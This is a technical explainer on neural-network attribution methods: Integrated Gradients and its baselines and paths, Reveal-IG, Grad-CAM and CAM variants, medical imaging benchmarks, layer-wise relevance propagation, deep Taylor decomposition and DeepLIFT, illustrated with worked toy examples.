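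*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves which additional axioms single out Integrated Gradients. One is affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature and its baseline are converted to different units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the path to (1, 2) to be a stretched copy of the path to (1, 1). Symmetry makes the path to (1, 1) straight, so every path is straight. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only method that satisfies both symmetry and scale invariance among those that use a single path without doubling back. Scale invariance also prevents the recoding problem that gradient × input had. Recording x₃ as x₃ − 1 changes its baseline to −1 but leaves its score at 0.5.

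Another of their results uses proportionality instead of assuming a path. This axiom requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients is again the only method that satisfies it together with linearity, completeness, scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. The first term of the small network depends only on x₁ + x₂, which is why its contribution is divided 1 to 2 between them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the axiom looks more natural for investors who share a payout than for features of a model. Unlike dollars, pixels in different places are usually not interchangeable.

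Other axioms lead to other ways of dividing the score among the inputs. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to x₁, the smaller input, which sets the value of f. Shapley values, which average over all orders of adding features, give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective". The uniqueness theorems are useful because they state the assumptions one accepts by choosing the method, but they can't prove that its map is the correct one.

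### Choosing a baseline

The formula multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels always score zero, as they do in gradient × input when black is encoded as 0. With a white baseline, white pixels always score zero instead. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a tutorial that averages the maps for a black and a white baseline, so that both black and white pixels can get nonzero scores.

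Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score close to zero and carries no signal. A near-zero score isn't enough, because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope may also score zero for "elephant", and using it as the baseline would mix features of the microscope into the map. For vision they use black images, partly because these bring out edges well. For text they set each word's embedding to zero. No real word has that embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values anyway. Zero has a clear meaning when f is a probability, as it is in their work, but not when f is a logit, so a map of a logit is best read as dividing up the difference f(x) − f(x′).

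The mean of the training data is a natural baseline for tabular data, where the map can explain why a patient's score differs from the average patient's. For images the mean is a shade of grey, and pixels of that shade get zero relevance. (Many image networks subtract the mean colour from their inputs, so a baseline of zeros may be grey, not black.) A mean baseline can also hide a feature that is already saturated at the mean. Suppose the small network's training data consist of (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2). Their mean is (1, 1, 1), where f is already 1.5, and the map for (1, 2, 1) is (0, 0, 0). The map is still complete, because f has the same value at both points.

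A blurred copy of the photograph, used as the baseline, keeps the broad areas of colour but removes detail. The resulting map shows what the detail added to the score, and a patch of clear blue sky gets a value close to zero because blurring barely changes it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline to missingness, since each baseline implicitly assumes something about what it means for a feature to be absent.

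Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed in 2021, draws many baselines from the training data, computes a map from each one and averages the maps. A program can avoid following every path in full by drawing a baseline and a position α together. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that one gradient at that point already gives an unbiased estimate. With the two training inputs above, the maps are (1/3, 2/3, 1/2) from (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1/2) from (2, 2, 2). Their average is (1/6, 1/3, 0), which sums to 0.5, the difference between f = 1.5 and the average training score of 1. x₃ scores zero because it lies exactly halfway between its two training values, while x₁ and x₂ keep some credit that the mean baseline removed.

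A single-colour baseline gives no relevance to pixels of that colour. Sampling baselines from many images avoids this, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often gives irrelevant background too much relevance. A likely reason is that a background pixel differs from the same pixel in most of the sampled images, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is rarely small. No baseline suits every purpose. Sarpong and Commey ask studies to report the baseline they used, which readers need to know when comparing two maps.

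### Inputs along the path

Integrated Gradients gives equal weight to the network's gradients at every point on the path, so the map depends on what kind of inputs those points are. With a black baseline, the midpoint is the same photograph at half brightness, which is still a plausible picture. If the baseline is another photograph, the midpoint is a double exposure, and the midpoint between two medical records may be a combination of values that no patient has. Classifiers are not trained to handle such off-distribution inputs.

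Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolated the effect with functions of two features. They moved a bump in the function around a circle and recorded the map at the fixed point (1, 1). The bump stayed far from that point, but the Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially when it crossed the line from the baseline to the point. On 100 photographs, they also found that the method collects most of its relevance early, while the path is still far from the input. In the small network, too, all the credit for x₁ and x₂ comes from the first third of the path. The method gets around saturation by including this early part, so discarding it would bring the problem back.

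Several variants keep the integral but change the path. Blur Integrated Gradients, as *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important pixels first, choosing those with small gradients at each step, so that the path avoids steep regions that add noise. Its map of a flower pot has less noise outside the pot. However, its path depends on the model, so a sum of two models may follow a different path from either one, in which case linearity fails.

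Other methods keep the intermediate points realistic with a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, so the map also depends on this second network. In the version that *FRInGe* (2026) tested, the path ends at the generative model's reconstruction of the photograph, so the map explains a slightly different picture.

### Reveal-IG

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, follows a path through probability distributions. At each stage it adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the class score over them. For a photograph, every colour value has a mean and a standard deviation. The path starts from pure noise, with a mean of 0 (the average colour, after the usual rescaling) and a standard deviation of 1. It ends with the mean at the pixel's actual value and a standard deviation of 0.25. A pixel's relevance is the change in the average score caused by the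 shift in its mean plus the change caused by the drop in its standard deviation. A pixel of the average colour can therefore have nonzero relevance, unlike in Integrated Gradients with that colour as the baseline.

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a standard image network. For the first two measures in the table, they restored pixels to a blurred photograph in order of relevance, removed them in the same order, and took the difference between the two average scores. One measure ranks pixels by positive relevance and the other by absolute value. "On object" is the share of positive relevance inside the object's outline. "Subset match" is the correlation between the total relevance of a random set of pixels and the change in the logit when those pixels are removed. The table includes Integrated Decision Gradients, which gives extra weight to the parts of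 the path where the logit changes fastest.

| Method | Positive ranking | Absolute ranking | On object | Subset match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.488 | −0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.518 | 0.020 |
| Expected gradients | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.505 | 0.014 |
| Guided | 0.104 | 0.133 | 0.579 | 0.036 |
| Decision | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.614 | 0.021 |
| Blur | 0.085 | 0.199 | 0.566 | 0.003 |
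| Reveal-IG | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.596 | 0.080 |

Reveal-IG is clearly better at distinguishing evidence for the class from evidence against it. Its positive-ranking score is more than twice that of the next method, and on a vision transformer, a different type of network, it leads by 0.495 to 0.269. Ignoring sign, Blur does about as well on ResNet-50. The subset match is poor for every method. Even for Reveal-IG, which scores 0.08, the summed relevance of a random set of pixels predicts very little of the effect of removing them.

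The advantage was smaller on three tabular tasks (bicycle rentals, house prices and wine quality), and KernelSHAP, a perturbation method, had the better signed ranking on all three. Reveal-IG's maps were much steadier than those of Integrated Gradients under small changes to the input. The largest relative change fell from 6.4 to 2.5, from 13.9 to 6.8 and from 5.5 to 2.2. Reveal-IG was slower, taking about 1.1 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.165 for Integrated Gradients, and about 1.5 seconds per row of the bicycle data, compared with a few milliseconds.

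Reveal-IG averages over many noisy inputs, which dilutes the influence of any one, and assigns most of the relevance late in the path, when the noisy copies resemble the photograph. The path still includes unrealistic inputs, since pure noise is as unlike a photograph as a black image is, and Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that treating pixels as independent ignores the correlations between them. Completeness also has a different meaning here. The relevance scores add up to the difference between the network's average outputs under noise at the start and end of the path, and the average at the end may differ from f(x).

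### Assumptions about the model and the data

Like the gradient map, Integrated Gradients requires access to the model's gradients, and these must exist at almost every point on the path. Lerma and Lucas show that this condition can fail in a ReLU network. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the integral is undefined there. Just off that line the map exists, but a small change in the input can reverse it. It assigns the whole output to x₁ at (1, 0.99) and to x₂ at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that kinks of this kind can make the map change abruptly, and that this cannot happen in a smooth model whose gradient changes at a bounded rate.

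The method also cannot show that features work together, a limitation Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the map (1/3, 2/3, 1/2) does not show that x₁ alone, or x₂ alone, would have filled the first term.

Integrated Gradients assumes that the data have a meaningful baseline and that the values between this baseline and the input make sense. Intermediate values make sense for brightness but not for a blood group encoded as zeros and ones, where the network has to process a patient who is, for example, 40% type A. The tabular version of Reveal-IG avoids such values by reweighting values that occur in the training data. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for decision trees, but it may still combine values that never occur together in one patient.

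## Grad-CAM

The gradient map and Integrated Gradients score every pixel, and their maps of photographs tend to be grainy. Grad-CAM scores the cells of a much coarser grid, often 14 × 14, which an image network computes a few layers before its output. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, so a map for "dog" is typically a blurry patch over the dog.

### Feature maps

The grid comes from the network's last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, small tables of weights that are often 3 × 3. The layer places each filter at every position of its input, multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and usually applies a ReLU. The results for each filter form a grid called its feature map, with high numbers wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In the first layer the pattern may be an edge. Later layers apply their filters to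 earlier feature maps, so their patterns can be parts of objects.

Networks also shrink the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring values. VGG-16, a standard image network, turns a photograph 224 pixels on a side into 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. The cells keep their order, so the top left cell still comes from the area around the top left corner. The fully connected layers that follow lose this layout, because every unit takes a weighted sum of all the cells. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) therefore use the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail. When they tried earlier layers, the maps located objects progressively worse.

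### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM needs a network that ends in average pooling, which means that it reduces each feature map Aᵏ to the mean of its cells. The class score is then a weighted sum of these means:

f = Σₖ wₖ · mean(Aᵏ)

A mean is a sum over the Z cells of the map, divided by Z. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

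f = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ · Aᵏᵢⱼ

The grid M is the class activation map. Its cells average to exactly the class score, so CAM has a form of completeness. CAM also needs no backward pass.

Most networks of the time did not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with average pooling and retrained. This raised the classification error of a VGG network from 31.2% to 33.4% and that of GoogLeNet from 31.9% to 35.0%. They also removed some late layers of GoogLeNet to get a grid of 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7.

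"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" introduced CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and used it to locate objects by drawing a box around the largest region above 20% of the map's maximum. On the ImageNet localisation test, with five guesses per photograph, the modified GoogLeNet failed on 42.9% of photographs, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. A hand-tuned rule for choosing boxes reduced GoogLeNet's failure rate to 37.1%. AlexNet, an older network trained on labelled boxes, failed on 34.2%.

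### Replacing the weights by averaged slopes

Grad-CAM avoids the retraining that CAM requires. In a network with several layers after the last feature maps, no single weight connects a feature map to a class, so Selvaraju and colleagues instead weight each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map's values.

1. Run the network forward and store the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer.
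2. Run the backward pass from the class score to that layer only, which gives the slope of f with respect to every cell.
3. Average the slopes over each feature map: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative cells to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image.

Take a network with two 2 × 2 feature maps, with a semicolon separating the rows:

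A¹ = [4, 0; 0, 0]
A² = [0, 0; 4, 4]
f = 2·mean(A¹) − mean(A²) = 2·1 − 2 = 0

Raising any cell of A¹ by 1 raises its mean by 1/4 and f by 0.5, while raising any cell of A² by 1 lowers f by 0.25. The weights are therefore 0.5 and −0.25, and the weighted sum is [2, 0; −1, −1]. The ReLU replaces the negative entries with 0, which gives [2, 0; 0, 0].

CAM uses the original weights, 2 and −1, and gives [8, 0; −4, −4], which is four times the Grad-CAM map before its ReLU. The same holds for any network that ends in average pooling, with Z as the factor. Scaling the map to its own maximum for display removes this factor, which is why Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM a generalisation of CAM.

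The ReLU has removed the evidence against the class. The cells add up to 0, which is the score, before the ReLU and to 2 after it, so a viewer sees a bright cell with no sign that equally strong evidence elsewhere cancels it. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells are likely to belong to other objects in the picture. It helps to locate objects. When they removed it, the share of photographs on which their single best guess failed rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. To show the evidence against a class, they reverse the sign of the slopes, which in the example gives [0, 0; 1, 1].

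A map can also look convincing for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" less than one in a quadrillion. The map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial changes, but it also means that the map has to be interpreted together with the class score.

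The enlargement uses bilinear interpolation, in which each new value is a weighted average of the nearest cells. Enlarging [2, 0; 0, 0] to 4 × 4 in the usual way gives a top row of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The third pixel falls within a cell that scores zero but still gets 0.5. The smooth fade at the edge of a Grad-CAM blob therefore comes from the interpolation and carries no information about the network.

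### When averaging the slopes goes wrong

If a network average-pools its feature maps, every cell of a map has the same slope, so step 3 loses no information. In other networks the slopes can differ from cell to cell. Suppose a network has one feature map, A = [4, 0; 0, 4], and the score is the value of the map's top left cell. The slopes are [1, 0; 0, 0], their average is 0.25, and Grad-CAM gives [1, 0; 0, 1]. The bottom right cell gets half of the relevance although the score doesn't depend on it.

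A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope, which gives the correct [4, 0; 0, 0]. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, found nearly identical scores for HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on ImageNet, as the algebra predicts for networks with average pooling. The difference is large for face recognition networks, which keep the cells separate instead of averaging them. Zhang and Günther deleted pixels from face photographs in order of relevance and measured how often the network still judged correctly whether two photographs showed the same person. Lower accuracy is better in this test, because deleting pixels that matter should cause more errors. For faces with glasses and their deepest network, accuracy averaged 72.6% over the deletions with Grad-CAM and 60.4% with a cell-by-cell version.

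Other variants change the weights or the resolution:

- **Grad-CAM++** weights the slopes cell by cell before combining them. Abhishek and Kamath report that it does significantly better on photographs with several objects of the same class.
- **Score-CAM** uses no slopes. It enlarges each feature map into a mask, runs the network on the masked photograph and takes the resulting class score as the weight. VGG-16 would need 512 runs for one map.
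- **Guided Grad-CAM** multiplies the enlarged map by a fine-grained map from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map whose backward pass also drops negative values at every ReLU.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM on 43 online workers, who saw only a map and had to say which of two objects it was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

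### What the coarse map is good for

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The model did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. The Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles. The team then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90%, and the new maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The coarse maps were precise enough because the team only needed them to notice a possible problem, which they could then check in the data.

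The Grad-CAM paper measured faithfulness by comparing each method's maps with occlusion maps, which record how much the score changes when a patch of the photograph is hidden. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM, 0.21 for CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation. Even the highest of these is weak, so Grad-CAM and occlusion maps will often differ on which regions mattered.

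### How much of the image a cell depends on

Stretching the grid over the photograph assumes that a cell's value depends on the patch beneath it. In VGG-16 that patch is 16 × 16 pixels. But a 3 × 3 filter also takes in each cell's neighbours, the next layer takes in their neighbours, and the shrinking of the grids multiplies the effect. A cell near the middle therefore depends on an area of 196 × 196 pixels, about three quarters of the photograph. The assumption can still be roughly right if the outer pixels have little influence.

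Zhang and Günther tested this with FAME, short for Feature Activation Map Explanation, which they adapted from a method for fooling networks. It changes the photograph x step by step so as to lower some quantity in the network:

x ← x − η · g / max|g|

Here g is the gradient of that quantity with respect to the pixels, and η is 1/255, about one level of brightness. After 500 steps, the map shows in slightly blurred grey how much each pixel has changed. To examine one cell, they lowered the sum of the absolute values of all the feature maps at that cell. The pixels that changed most are the ones that can be altered to suppress the cell's activations.

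In ResNet101, a deep image network with a final grid of 7 × 7 cells, some cells depended on a small part of a photographed bear, such as an ear, while others depended on areas extending across the body and into the background. In face recognition networks, the mismatch between a cell's position and the area it depended on grew with depth. The cells of a shallow network mostly depended on fixed local areas, but in two deeper networks the top row of cells depended on the centre of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarging the grid is unreliable for deep networks. They support this with example pictures but do not measure how far the area a typical cell depends on differs from its patch of the image. Their evidence undermines the step from cells to pixels but not the arithmetic of CAM, which still divides the score exactly among the cells.

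FAME can also make a relevance map directly by lowering the class logit instead of a cell. Zhang and Günther compared it with CAM methods on five photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They measured overlap as shared area divided by combined area, as in Katakam's tests, with the map cut off at 0.3 or 0.5 of its maximum. The removal scores are higher when removing the top 10%, 30% or 50% of pixels damages the network's performance more. FullGradCAM also uses slopes at the input and at all earlier feature maps.

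| Method | Overlap, 0.3 | Overlap, 0.5 | Removal, 10% | Removal, 30% | Removal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.8% | 23.4% | 0.27 | 1.04 | 2.26 |
| FullGradCAM | 48.8% | 33.1% | 0.25 | 1.02 | 2.29 |
| FAME | 46.1% | 29.1% | 0.43 | 1.15 | 2.17 |

FAME is much better at picking out the most important tenth of the pixels. Its lead shrinks at 30% of the pixels, and at 50% both other methods do better. FullGradCAM covers the objects best, but Zhang and Günther note that a classifier may not need the whole object. FAME is also slower. It took about 35 minutes on 700 pairs of faces, compared with 6 for Grad-CAM.

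### Chest X-rays

Doctors are among the intended users of these maps, and a map that marks the wrong part of a lung could mislead them. In 2022 Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren, Adriel Saporta and colleagues published a benchmark of seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well humans agree. The team measured how much the maps and the three radiologists' outlines overlapped the reference outlines. They also measured the hit rate, which is how often a map's highest point, or the point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline.

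Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. Its overlap was 76% lower for lung lesions but higher than the radiologists' for two findings. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the maps as consistently worse than human radiologists, which is true of the averages but not of every finding.

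The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. The team suspects the coarse grid is to blame, since with 14 cells across an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels wide. But the classifier may also have used something other than the finding. It was excellent at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, yet the map's highest point lay on the device in only 36% of cases. The benchmark results don't show whether the map misrepresented what the classifier used or the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image.

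Two studies from 2026 report better results, each for its own classifier. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps, all from correctly classified chest X-rays, and found that 95% matched the expected region at least partly, which is a lenient standard. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* used a stricter test, comparing the maps for 912 CT images with lesions that radiologists had outlined. The average overlap was 0.72 and the hit rate was 91%. Most of the missed lesions were faint or smaller than 3 mm. Three radiologists also read the images without the maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter, but both gains may come partly from seeing the same images a second time.

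## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score f(x) at a network's output and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer. It then divides each unit's share among the units in the layer below, and continues until the score has reached the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to produce relevance scores that add up to f(x).

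Suppose unit i has output aᵢ and feeds unit j in the layer above through the weight wᵢⱼ. It contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ to unit j, whose ReLU receives the sum

zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

where the constant bⱼ is called the bias. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule passes back to each input of j a share in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The relevance of unit i is the sum of the shares it gets from all the units it feeds.

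Without biases, the shares of relevance that unit j passes to its inputs add up to Rⱼ, so the total relevance in every layer is f(x). This property is called conservation, and it is the layer-by-layer counterpart of completeness. With a bias, the inputs of unit j receive Rⱼ·(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) in total, and the bias absorbs the rest.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by the conservation constraints, which many rules satisfy. They also show that conservation isn't enough to make a map sensible. At (1, 2, 1), the hidden units of the small network contribute 3, −2 and 0.5 to f = 1.5. Dividing 1.5 in proportion to their absolute values gives 0.82, 0.55 and 0.14. This conserves relevance (apart from rounding), but it counts h₂ as evidence for the class although h₂ lowers the score.

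### The basic rule is gradient × input

The basic rule gives the hidden units relevances of 3, −2 and 0.5. The next step goes as follows:

- h₁ received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2.
- h₂ received 1 from x₁, 2 from x₂ and −1 from its bias, which add up to 2. Its relevance of −2 splits into −1, −2 and +1.
- h₃ received everything from x₃, which gets 0.5.

The scores for x₁ and x₂ cancel, so the map is (0, 0, 0.5), and the bias of h₂ absorbs the remaining 1. Gradient × input gave the same map. Ancona and colleagues prove, by induction from the output down, that the two methods agree in every ReLU network.

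The claim is that every unit's relevance equals its output times the slope of f with respect to that output, Rⱼ = aⱼ·∂f/∂aⱼ. This is true of the output unit, where the relevance is f and the slope is 1. If it is true of one layer, the basic rule gives the layer below

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ

For a ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which is the slope of the ReLU. By the chain rule, the last sum is ∂f/∂aᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢ·∂f/∂aᵢ holds for the lower layer too. At the inputs, this gives Rᵢ = xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ.

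With other activation functions, the basic rule replaces the slope with the ratio of a unit's output to its input. This works for the hyperbolic tangent, where the ratio is the average slope between zero and the input. It fails for the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance in sigmoid networks was concentrated on a few features and the maps had little meaning.

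### Other rules give other maps

Even in a ReLU network, an individual share can become very large when zⱼ is close to zero, because positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

This is the ε rule. The added term absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε absorbs all of it.

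The αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. With zᵢⱼ⁺ for a contribution that is positive and zᵢⱼ⁻ for one that is negative (each zero otherwise), Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, write it as

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α·zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, where α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

The sums run over all inputs of unit j. (Bach and colleagues use a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. They also include the biases in the sums, so biases absorb some of the relevance.) If β is above zero, the rule conserves relevance only at units with both positive and negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, h₁ would pass on twice the relevance it received, because it has no negative contributions to offset the doubling.

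The γ rule keeps both signs but gives positive contributions extra weight. In the form that Sixt and Landgraf (2022) analyse in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, it amounts to

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γ·zᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γ·zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

As γ grows, this approaches the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which follows positive contributions only.

On the small network, the positive-only rule assigns no relevance to h₂ and divides 1.5 between h₁ and h₃ in the ratio 3 to 0.5, so h₁ gets 1.29 and h₃ gets 0.21. It then divides h₁'s share between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 2, so the map is (0.43, 0.86, 0.21).

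| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ε = 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| γ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0 |

The relevance map depends on the choice of rule. Even x₃, whose contribution is clearly 0.5, receives a relevance anywhere from 0.15 to 0.50. The positive-only rule gives x₃ too little because it counts h₁'s full contribution of 3, although h₂ cancels 2 of that.

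Montavon and colleagues compared settings of the αβ rule on handwritten digits. With α = 1, the maps had no negative relevance. With α = 2, negative relevance made up 5% of the total and appeared in sensible places, such as the broken upper loop of an 8. With α = 3, it rose to 30% and seemed random. They recommend α = 1 as the default, and α = 2 if negative relevance is needed or the map is too diffuse. If neither works, they suggest trying more rules and choosing by a measure of map quality, though the result then depends on how good that measure is.

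### Deep Taylor decomposition

The main theoretical justification for the positive-only rule comes from Taylor expansion. Choose a root point x̃, an input at which f is zero, and expand f around it:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term of the Taylor expansion is a candidate relevance score. For a deep network, a good root point is hard to find, and the nearest one may look the same as the original image, so the differences xᵢ − x̃ᵢ would be uninformative. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this problem by expanding one unit at a time.

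Deep Taylor decomposition assumes that a unit's relevance is its output multiplied by a positive constant. The relevance then behaves like a ReLU unit, with constant slopes wherever the unit is on, so a first-order Taylor expansion is exact up to the point where the unit switches off. The method searches for that point by shrinking the inputs that have positive weights.

The unit h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has the value 2 at (1, 2). Shrinking both inputs in proportion reduces its output to zero at (1/3, 2/3). The inputs fall by 2/3 and 4/3, and because both slopes are 1, these amounts are their shares of the relevance. The shares add up to 2 and have the ratio 1 to 2, as under the positive-only rule. Montavon and colleagues derive the rule in this way for any ReLU unit with a zero or negative bias, and they advise training networks with such biases.

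Other root points lead to other rules. The nearest point at which h₂ switches off is (0, 1), which gives x₁ and x₂ a share of 1 each. Choosing the nearest point produces the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The basic rule corresponds to the root point (0, 0), which isn't valid here because h₂ switches off partway between the input and that point.

For pixels, the root point should stay within the allowed range of brightness. This leads to a special rule for the first layer, with shares in proportion to

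xᵢ·wᵢⱼ − low·wᵢⱼ⁺ − high·wᵢⱼ⁻

where low and high are the values for black and white. A black pixel encoded as 0 can have nonzero relevance under this rule if its weight is negative, which gradient × input doesn't allow.

Sixt and Landgraf dispute that the theory supports the maps. Their first objection is that a first-order expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning that no unit switches on or off between them. Expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge this region, and the usual rules don't guarantee that the root points stay inside it. Sixt and Landgraf tested 1,000 random inputs to an untrained three-layer network with ten units per layer. Every rule they tested put some root points outside the region, and for one rule only 38.7% of the root points even had the same gradient as the input. Some root points gave the same network output as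 the input, so they could not explain that output.

The second objection concerns how the root points are chosen. If they stay fixed as the input moves slightly, the full recursive theory reduces to the ordinary gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point. If they move with the input, their derivatives enter the formula, and a suitable choice of root points can justify any map. This objection is harder to answer than the first because it is a proof about the theory itself. The first relied on a small untrained network, which showed that the assumption can fail but not how badly it fails in trained networks.

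Deep Taylor decomposition covers only part of the αβ family. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains the whole family by describing the backward pass as a game. Two players move from the output towards the inputs, deciding at each unit whether to stop and which connection to follow. A connection with a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. An input's value in the αβ map is then f(x) times the difference between the suitably weighted frequencies with which play reaches that input on one player's turn and on the other's. This gives every αβ map an exact meaning, but the user still has to choose α and β.

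### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT propagates differences from a baseline instead of the contributions themselves. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and starts from f(x) minus the score at the baseline. Its Rescale rule, with bars for values at the baseline, is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢⱼ) / (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ) · Rⱼ

The biases cancel in the differences, so they absorb nothing.

With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the relevances of the hidden units are again 3, −2 and 0.5. The sum entering h₂ rises by 3, from −1 at the baseline to 2 at the input. x₁ contributes 1 of this rise and x₂ contributes 2, so h₂'s relevance of −2 is split into −2/3 for x₁ and −4/3 for x₂. Adding the 1 and 2 they get from h₁ gives the map (1/3, 2/3, 1/2), the same map that Integrated Gradients produces.

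DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with its average slope between the baseline and the input, then multiplies these averages through the layers. Its scores can differ from those of Integrated Gradients because the chain rule doesn't generally hold for average slopes. Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT to be a good, faster approximation of Integrated Gradients in most of their image and text tests. It failed in recurrent networks whose units multiply signals together, where its scores may not add up to the change in f. Both methods depend on the choice of baseline.

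### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation, the source of the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, drops negative signals on the backward pass. If gⱼ is the signal that arrives at unit j, unit i below receives

gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · [1 if zⱼ > 0, otherwise 0] · max(0, gⱼ)

Deconvolution, an earlier method, leaves out the factor in square brackets, so a positive signal also passes through units that were off.

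In the small network, the signals at the hidden units are 1, −1 and 0.5. Guided backpropagation sets the −1 to zero, which gives the map (1, 1, 0.5). Deconvolution gives the same map because all three units are on. If x₃ were −1, h₃ would be off, and guided backpropagation would give x₃ zero, while deconvolution would still give it 0.5.

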